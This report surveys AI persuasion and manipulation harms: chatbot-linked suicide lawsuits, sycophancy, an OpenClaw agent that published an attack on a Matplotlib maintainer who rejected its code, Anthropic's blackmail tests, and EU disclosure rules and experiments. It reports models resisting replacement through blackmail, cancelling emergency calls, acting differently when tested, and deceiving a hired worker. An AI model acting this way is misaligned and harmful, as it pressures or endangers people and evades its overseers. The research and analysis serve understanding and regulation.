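- In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a close attachment to one of its characters. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and those of several other families.
- In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.
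- In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing harm through ChatGPT. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned delusions or mental health crises in people who survived.

A legal complaint presents one side's account, and a settlement does not decide what caused the harm. Chat records can show that a model said something dangerous, which may be reason enough to change the model, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. For example, someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and the long conversation may then make the illness worse.

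The number of users makes individual cases even harder to interpret. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at roughly the world rate of nine per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 would do so annually even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have confided in it, and some of their conversations would look disturbing afterwards. Similarly, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That implies about 560,000 people, but many of them would have been ill even without the chatbot.

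Researchers could learn more by comparing people with similar psychiatric histories who use chatbots to different degrees, or by checking whether hospital admissions change when a company releases a more or less sycophantic model. The GPT-4o update was available too briefly for the second method, since OpenAI began withdrawing it after four days. The evidence so far makes it plausible that chatbots worsen delusions in some vulnerable people, but is too limited to estimate reliably how many.

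### Changing the models

After the April withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. This policy addresses its earlier mistake, but outsiders can't easily check how strictly OpenAI applies it. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when a model agrees with a false belief. Their correction changes the training as little as possible, but it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

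Making chatbots less warm has better experimental support. In the four-week trial, people found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones but became less attached to them. A developer could therefore reduce attachment without making its product seem less useful, but it would have a commercial reason not to, because moderately warm versions were the most appealing. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 had become steadily warmer.

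Crisis routing is meant for the most dangerous conversations. Software scans for signs of suicidal thinking, and the chatbot then gives a helpline number or passes the conversation to a model with stricter training. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80% in its own tests. The tests measured the model's answers, not whether users got help. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, a chatbot can also repeatedly refer a user to help without interrupting the conversation that worries the user's family.

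Age limits are a blunter measure. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. About three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. But a ban depends on knowing users' ages, and teenagers can switch to a general-purpose assistant. A ban also does nothing for adults, whom most of the research on sycophancy and attachment studied.

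### California's companion chatbot law

California combined several of these measures in Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Their operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
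- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors

Starting in July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

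The crisis procedure and the right to sue are probably the most useful parts, since they give companies a reason to act before someone is harmed. The reminders look weaker, because participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached in conversations of five to ten minutes a day, and a reminder after three hours would never have appeared. Disclosure also seems unlikely to reduce sycophancy's effects, since Cheng and colleagues found that people who thought their adviser was an AI were just as easily convinced that they themselves were right.

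The law also does not prohibit excessive agreement. A chatbot could identify itself as an AI, send every reminder on time and still tell a frightened user that his neighbours are spying on him. The annual reports will count referrals, but a higher number could mean either that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress.

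## AI agents that put pressure on people

Unlike a companion chatbot, which mostly affects the person who chose to use it, an agent that acts through its own online accounts also deals with people who didn't choose to use it. Some of them can block its task. In February 2026, for example, a volunteer programmer named Scott Shambaugh rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published an attack on him.

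### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying it has about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project many poor contributions, so its maintainers required each contribution to involve a human who understood the change.

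The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online with little supervision. It submitted a small speed improvement for an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer writing up the issue than the fix would have taken, because he wanted new programmers to learn from it. He closed the agent's request on 10 February.

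Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder". The post was about 1,100 words long. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent researched Shambaugh, accused him of bias and "gatekeeping", and made claims that he disputed. PC Gamer reports that Shambaugh complained that the agent used the language of oppression.

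This was public pressure rather than blackmail, because the agent published its attack without first threatening to do so. Shambaugh could weigh the argument that maintainers should judge code on its merits. But the attack on his character also gave him a reason to give in that was unrelated to the code.

Shambaugh did not give in, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding. But about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is his impression of the comments he came across, so it cannot show how many people changed their minds.

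The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotes that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract the article. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised at once that the author was an agent and began drafting a public reply the same day.

### How far the operator's instructions explain it

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement, quoted in The Shamblog, that described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work, including its exchanges on the code-hosting site GitHub. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

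The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. In the version the operator shared, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. The only firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared.

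The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and the firm rule arguably forbade it. But the agent had a combative personality, a blog for describing its disputes and standing permission to answer critics without asking. To go on the attack, it only had to treat a refusal as an attempt to bully it. Shambaugh points out that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people usually use to bypass a model's safeguards.

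Even with these instructions, whether the agent attacks depends a lot on chance. The agent also dealt with other projects, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack. A researcher could replay the refusal hundreds of times with this file and with OpenClaw's default one, then compare how often the agent attacks. The test would have to cover several models, because the operator had switched between them.

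It also remains uncertain whether the operator was telling the truth. Shambaugh considers three explanations:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval (75%).
- The operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted it in an ordinary chat (5%).

His main evidence for the first explanation is the agent's activity record. The Shamblog shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have by hand. This makes the third explanation unlikely, but it doesn't help much in deciding between the first two, since an operator could have sent the agent a one-line order at any time. The agent posted a copy of SOUL.md that matched the operator's, but the operator controlled the agent and could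 have arranged the match. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but adds that prompting one to do it is trivial.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Long before today's chatbots, writers on AI risk argued that a system that could only talk could still act through the people it talked to. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. However, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.

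In June 2025, Anthropic published a more systematic set of tests under the title *Agentic Misalignment*. Willison describes the set-up in *Agentic Misalignment*. A model handled email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It could learn from the messages that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the person responsible was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

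Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In a second scenario, models could leak confidential information to a competitor. In a third, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. The table combines figures from Willison and from Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025).

| Model | Developer | Blackmailed | Cancelled the emergency call |
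|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 94% |

Each rate comes from about 100 runs, so the gap between 80% and 96% is too large to be chance. But all the runs used nearly the same story, and a model's rate in one story doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. Of the six models in the table, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate and the highest rate of cancelling the call. Two models outside the table also had the chance to cancel it. GPT-4.5 Preview did so in 7% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 0%.

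### What raised or lowered the rate

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning described the situation as real than when it described it as a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. If the belief caused the difference, tests that look artificial would understate what a model might do in real use.

The models faced replacement, which seems to suggest that they blackmailed to save themselves. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with four open reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again.

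Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after researchers removed them one to four times, and the final decision hardly changed. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model had an even chance of blackmailing, a change of that size would shift the chance by roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect on the decision.

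Macar and colleagues conclude that the models' talk of survival is mostly a justification added to a decision with other causes. However, removing a sentence about survival from a model's reasoning does not remove the planned replacement from the emails, so the threat may have influenced the model even when its reasoning didn't mention it.

The same study tried to prevent blackmail by inserting doubts or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences the researchers wrote had almost no effect, but sentences the model itself had generated at that point in its reasoning worked much better, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Developers therefore probably can't prevent blackmail by pasting a standard warning into a model's reasoning.

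### The objection that the scenario was contrived

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that such tests provide little evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. The story put the model under strong pressure, left it no other way to reach its goal, and gave it an affair to use as leverage. A model that does what the story sets up may only be playing the role it was given.

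They also object that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, might waver between the two without alarming anyone. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down when told to may be responding to conflicting instructions in the same way.

Anthropic had conceded much of this when it published the tests. It wrote that it had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", that real workplaces offer more alternatives, and that placing so many important facts side by side might have prompted the models to use them all. At the time, it knew of no real case. But it argued that similar behaviour in models from several companies pointed to a general weakness, and that safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour.

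The critics are right that a 96% blackmail rate in this story is almost no evidence of how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. The tests are better evidence for Anthropic's narrower claim that models that normally refuse harmful requests may still choose a harmful action when they work as agents.

The Matplotlib incident weakens one part of the objection because the agent, if it acted alone, attacked Shambaugh when it could have moved on to another project, asked its operator or found a task open to AI contributions. The point about role-play is also less reassuring outside a test, since the agent attacked a real person even if it was only acting out the character in its file.

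### What later models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, traces the earlier behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The researchers think that when the model was given an agent's job, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

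The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, which initially misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests:

- Examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also discussed its values and ethics reduced it to about 3%.
- Chats in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice worked equally well, with about a twenty-eighth of the data.

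In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The perfect scores may overstate how well the models behave, for two reasons. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. The scenario has also been public since June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it and recognise it. This could raise their scores if models behave better when they think they are being tested, as Opus 4 seemed to.

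Newer Claude models have also improved on a broader set of automated tests, so recognition probably isn't the whole explanation. But Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Other developers' models may differ. *TrustMI* (2026) repeated Anthropic's tests on six open models. In one version, the model was given an explicit goal and threatened with replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of these runs, and the other five models never did. With about 25 runs per model, Qwen's true rate could be from 57% to 89%. Some of the smaller models may have scored zero because they did not recognize the opportunity. When the researchers altered Qwen's internal activity to change how much it trusted its user, its rate ranged from 8% to 92%.

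### Responsibility and remedies

The operator of the Matplotlib agent gave it accounts and a blog, and told it to answer people without asking. That makes the operator responsible for the attack, even if it came as a surprise. An operator can revoke an agent's passwords or switch it off, although the agent argued in a comment quoted on The Shamblog that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. It was gone by 21 February, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

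Shambaugh wants rules under which AI agents are identifiable, their owners are traceable and liable, and platforms must enforce both. Identifying the agent as an AI would alone have changed little here, since its website already said that it was not a person. Shambaugh needed to know who ran it. The operator had spread the work over several AI providers, so none of them could see everything the agent did.

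GitHub was better placed because it hosted both the code request and the blog. A platform like this could require a verified contact for every agent and keep the contact private unless someone makes a serious complaint. Operators could still lie about who they are or pass their agents off as people.

Limits on what an agent can publish would work even if nobody knew who operated it. They need to be technical, since a written rule against being an "asshole" did not stop the attack. An operator could let an agent submit code and answer questions about it without giving it a blog password. A cap on messages to strangers would also help with milder nuisances. In December 2025, for example, agents in a project called AI Village sent prominent open-source programmers unwanted messages as "acts of kindness", which Willison says wasted the programmers' time.

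Such limits make agents less useful, but an agent can fix bugs without writing essays about the people who review its code. Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido whom Shambaugh quotes, overstates the conflict between usefulness and safety in saying of OpenClaw that "it's only useful when it's dangerous".

Human approval is more flexible. An agent could send routine replies by itself but wait for permission before it contacts someone new, names a person in public or mentions anyone's private life. The last condition would have held the blackmail emails at Summit Bridge for approval. The Matplotlib agent sometimes reported comments to its operator before answering, which allowed a simple form of approval, but the operator gave this up to save effort. Approval is therefore more likely to work if the software requires it for certain messages than if each operator can turn it off.

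People who approve dozens of messages a day may also stop reading them closely. Researchers could test this by hiding a few veiled threats among an agent's ordinary emails and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the Matplotlib operator did order the attack, an approval step would have made no difference, because the operator would have been the one giving approval.

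## European rules on manipulation and disclosure, and developers' tests

Operators can switch off an approval step they find tiresome unless someone else can require it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 lets authorities require some safeguards. Article 5 bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, and Article 50 requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess the risks those models create. The earlier cases help show what each rule could achieve.

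### What an authority must show under Article 5

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. An authority that wants to apply Article 5(1)(a) must show all of the following:

- Someone placed the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
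- The techniques materially distorted people's behaviour, or aimed to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result was significant harm to someone, or such harm was reasonably likely.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here the authority does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but it must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, so a companion app that exploits lonely adults would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a).

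The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the Commission's reading, manipulation can be illegal even if nobody intended it, including when a model learned it from human feedback. That would cover the simulated chatbot therapist that learned to encourage harmful habits in the users who rewarded it. But the Commission would excuse "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider had taken appropriate precautions, so a developer is in a better legal position if it tests for manipulation before release.

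Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

### Which earlier cases the ban would cover

Most of the earlier cases happened outside the EU or before the ban applied, so the table gives a probable result for similar conduct in the EU today.

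| Conduct | Banned? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned relative or colleague asks for money | Yes | Deception causes a large loss |
| A companion makes a user dependent and encourages self-harm | Probably | Severe harm is reasonably likely |
| An assistant promotes payday loans to someone in financial trouble | Possibly | It may exploit hardship, but the loss must be significant |
| A bookshop assistant pushes sponsored books | No | The harm is too small |
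| A chatbot hides its political aim | Probably not | Significant harm is hard to show |
| A chatbot invents evidence for a conspiracy theory | Sometimes | It depends on what believers then do |
| An agent publicly attacks someone who rejected its code | Probably not | The target did not change his decision |

Fraud is the clearest case, and the European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice. Fraudsters cannot use the exemption for personal activity, because it excludes crime. But fraud was already illegal, and an administrative fine is unlikely to deter a gang that the police cannot find. The ban may have more effect on legitimate suppliers, which must take feasible precautions against foreseeable misuse. For example, a company that let anyone clone a stranger's voice would have to explain why it did not check for consent.

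The Commission's example of a banned companion app is one that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and so risks suicidal behaviour. An appealing, human-like companion is lawful if it is not likely to cause serious harm. The few points of extra sadness in the four-week trial would be far below that threshold. Characters that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye use a manipulative technique, but an authority would still have to show that serious harm was reasonably likely. This would be easier if the users were children, because the Commission sets a lower threshold of harm for them. The authority would not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which has been the hardest question in the lawsuits.

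In the bookshop experiment, the assistant clearly changed what people chose, but the worst result was that someone chose a less suitable e-book. EU consumer law fits this case better because it has no threshold of significant harm. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead consumers through the way it is presented, and the bookshop models mostly influenced people this way.

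Promoting payday loans comes closer to what the ban covers. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm targeting poor neighbourhoods with advertisements for predatory financial products, and it accepts that being deep in debt can count as a vulnerable economic situation. But in the loan tests, the instruction was to promote the lenders in general, and the user's money troubles came up in the conversation. A company could argue that it had not singled out poor people, though the law also covers unintentional exploitation.

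The largest gap in the rules concerns political persuasion. The Commission's description of lawful persuasion includes openness about the system's objectives, so a chatbot with a hidden political aim does not qualify. But the ban in Article 5 also requires significant harm, by which the Commission mainly means physical, psychological and financial harm, though wider damage to society may also count. A voter who changes her mind about a tax has suffered none of these harms. A covert campaign that slightly shifted the views of a million voters could damage an election without seriously harming any one of them, and it is unclear whether Article 5 would apply.

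### The duty to identify an AI

Article 50 does not require proof of harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design those systems so that people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to chatbots, voice assistants, companions, agents and bots on social networks. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the system an "assistant".

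Providers can leave out the notice if users would obviously know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding tool that only professional developers can use. A chatbot open to the general public will rarely qualify, because children and people who know little about AI may use it.

AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat the notice, though the Commission sets no interval like the three hours in California's companion law. Providers must also ensure that a system identifies itself as AI when someone asks. The models in the romance-baiting study never disclosed that they were AI, which would have broken this rule.

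The Commission also expects agents to disclose whom they are acting for. Scott Shambaugh did not have this information when the Matplotlib agent attacked him. But Article 50 only requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, so a company could challenge the Commission's reading in court. An open-source licence would not exempt a system like OpenClaw from Article 50, but someone would have to decide which of the people who wrote, configured and ran the agent counts as its provider.

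Several other covert uses of AI would escape the rule:

- A scam worker who pastes ChatGPT's replies into WhatsApp is a person talking to a person, so the victim need not receive a notice.
- A system that researchers build and use only for science is exempt. The Commission gives the example of a study on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A repeat of the secret Reddit experiment might qualify, but the Commission also says that a related exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.
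- An AI-written article on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the review of such an article must be substantive and that any material change an AI makes afterwards ends the exemption. A newspaper that properly edited an article from one of Iran's invented journalists could therefore publish it without a label. A label would not have revealed the main deception, which was about who had sent the article and why.

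Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but people who never suspect they are dealing with a bot have no reason to.

### What the EU postponed

The identity duty started on time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but it delayed only one transparency duty, which requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August were given until 2 December 2026 to comply, while new systems had to comply from August.

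The longer delays apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to decide who receives credit. The main rules for these systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The ban on manipulation stayed in force, and the EU added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The changes also weakened a duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support this. Neither version required companies to teach the public how chatbots persuade.

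### Three versions of the same conversation

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested the reasoning behind the identity duty in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty took effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults each talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The model received a prompt from the *Levers* experiments that told it to supply facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. They rated the policy before and after two to six rounds of chat.

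The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and its server had no information about which notice a participant had seen. One group saw no notice. The identity group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" label and an explanation that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this during the chat. The intent group saw the same card with three additions: a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, and the wording of its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Both groups had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

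| Group | Participants | Change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 |
| Identity notice | 494 | 13.1 |
| Identity and intent notice | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjusting for initial attitudes and the policy discussed, the difference between the identity notice and no notice was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 3.7 points would be too small to matter, so this is good evidence that the notice had almost no effect, not just a failure to detect one. The notice also did not make people feel more manipulated or less warm towards the chatbot.

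The intent notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the identity notice alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the intent notice looked for flaws in the arguments more often, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot five points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for it, which gives campaigns another reason not to show such a notice voluntarily.

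### Why the label failed

In the identity group, 97.8% of participants remembered the label afterwards, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, including people who had seen no notice. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no notice falsely remembered a label.

Identity notices can still be useful, because this result applies to people who already know they are talking to a machine. Members of the Reddit forum and most participants in the week-long WhatsApp experiment did not know this, so a notice would have corrected a false belief. Even then, it might have protected them more against misplaced friendship or fake testimony than against ordinary arguments, since a chatbot in an earlier American experiment was no less persuasive when it called itself an AI.

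The size of the intent effect is less certain than its direction. None of the groups had a neutral conversation, so the changes in the table may include some drift. If that drift was two points towards the policy, the chatbot's own effect fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, a cut of about 60% instead of half. After reading that a machine would try to change their opinion, some people may also have understated their change to avoid looking easily led.

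Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out other limits. They cannot tell which part of the notice worked, and telling users that the chatbot would hide its aim may have mattered more than telling them the aim. They tested one model with one prompt, on policies chosen because chatbots had changed opinions on them before. Users might stop noticing the warning after seeing it many times. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, but in real life some people would leave as soon as they saw the notice, which would protect them completely.

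The campaign framing may also have made the measured effect too small, because even the group without a notice knew that a campaign was promoting the policy. Someone who uses an apparently neutral assistant for homework knows much less about its aims, so they would learn more from an honest notice.

In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed at most about a sixth of the persuasive assistant's advantage over the neutral one, and even that could be due to chance. Shoppers without a strong preference may accept a recommendation they know is biased because checking the alternatives takes effort. People asked about a public policy can resist more easily by keeping their opinion.

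### How an intent rule could be enforced

The EU already has a partial model in its 2024 regulation on political advertising. Political advertisements must name their sponsor, and advertisers who use personal data to choose who sees them must explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern chatbots, but propose similar disclosure rules for them. They also want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because otherwise an operator could state a harmless purpose and pursue another.

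A workable rule would first need to define which aims require a notice. Almost every commercial chatbot has instructions, and if each one needed a notice, people would soon click past them. The duty could apply when an operator instructs or trains a model to favour a particular product, candidate or position. The notice would have to name that aim. A notice such as "We may personalise your experience" would not give people the information that worked in the experiment.

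An authority could then check the notice in two ways:

- It could require the operator to keep dated copies of the chatbot's instructions and compare them with what users saw. A company that supplies the model through its own servers could confirm that the copies are genuine.
- It could hold test conversations with the chatbot and with the same model without the operator's instructions. A consistent lean towards one product or party would show up as a difference between the two.

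The tests would be important because instructions do not show an aim that someone has trained into the model. To find such an aim, the auditor would need to compare the model with an earlier version. Auditors could do neither check on an operator who runs an open model in secret. An intent rule would therefore work best for companies and campaigns that operate openly, including those that run the most popular assistants.

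### A warning that does not depend on the operator

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a four-sentence warning, a measure that needs no cooperation from the persuader. The warning said that LLMs can sound convincing when they are wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

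In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their opinions with their choice of which of two charities would receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some saw an extra sentence revealing which side the chatbot would take. The chatbots argued against people's existing views, or for a randomly chosen side if those views were near the middle of the scale.

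| Experiment and warning | Reduction in persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Fifteen questions, general warning | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| Fifteen questions, specific warning | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Together, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction was only 2.1 points, because the chatbots moved opinions much less in some conversations than in others. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many points a warning would reduce persuasion by in a different setting.

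The specific warning did not work significantly better than the general one. The comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that people mainly need to know that a chatbot may have an aim, and can often work out what the aim is from what it writes. The failure of the EU label is also consistent with this, because the label disclosed that the chatbot was a machine but did not mention any aim.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. This does not show that they became better at telling honest chatbots from manipulative ones, because every chatbot in the experiments had instructions to persuade. Orchinik and Rand want future studies to test whether warnings also weaken useful persuasion, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories. People read the warning immediately before the conversation, so a lesson at school or a notice seen weeks earlier might have a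 much smaller effect.

The measures protect people from different things:

| Measure | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 ban | Manipulation that causes serious harm | Small harms spread over many people |
| Identity notice | Mistaking a machine for a person | Arguments from a known chatbot |
| Intent notice | Hidden aims of operators who comply | Operators who lie or hide |
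| General warning | Some persuasion by any operator, if users see the warning in time | Persuasion that works despite suspicion |

With all three notices, the user still has to resist the persuasion. An instruction to be truthful limits the chatbot instead, so it could be used together with a notice. Neither approach helps much when the user wants to be persuaded, as people often do when a chatbot tells them they were right in a quarrel.

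### Manipulation as a risk that developers must assess

Authorities usually act on a chatbot after people have started using it, but developers can measure how persuasive a model is before release. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

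Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, must always consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It highlights long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

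This definition covers the political campaigns that Article 5 probably misses, because it is based on the effect on a population and does not require serious harm to an individual. Signatories must estimate how a model could cause the harm described in the definition, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code sets no threshold, in points on an attitude scale, above which a model is too persuasive to release.

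Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, have the same legal duty but must show another way that they meet it. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect, and following one does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied. The code's influence therefore depends on how closely the AI Office examines the reports.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and human studies

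Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

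To develop a test, Akbulut and colleagues at the company studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. Some versions of the model were explicitly told to use manipulative techniques, while others were told only to change the participant's mind.

Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make a model better at changing beliefs and choices, so a developer cannot judge how dangerous a model is just by counting manipulative phrases in its answers. The results also differed by subject and country, and the model was least successful on health. A developer that tested only American voters could therefore miss a problem with Indian investors.

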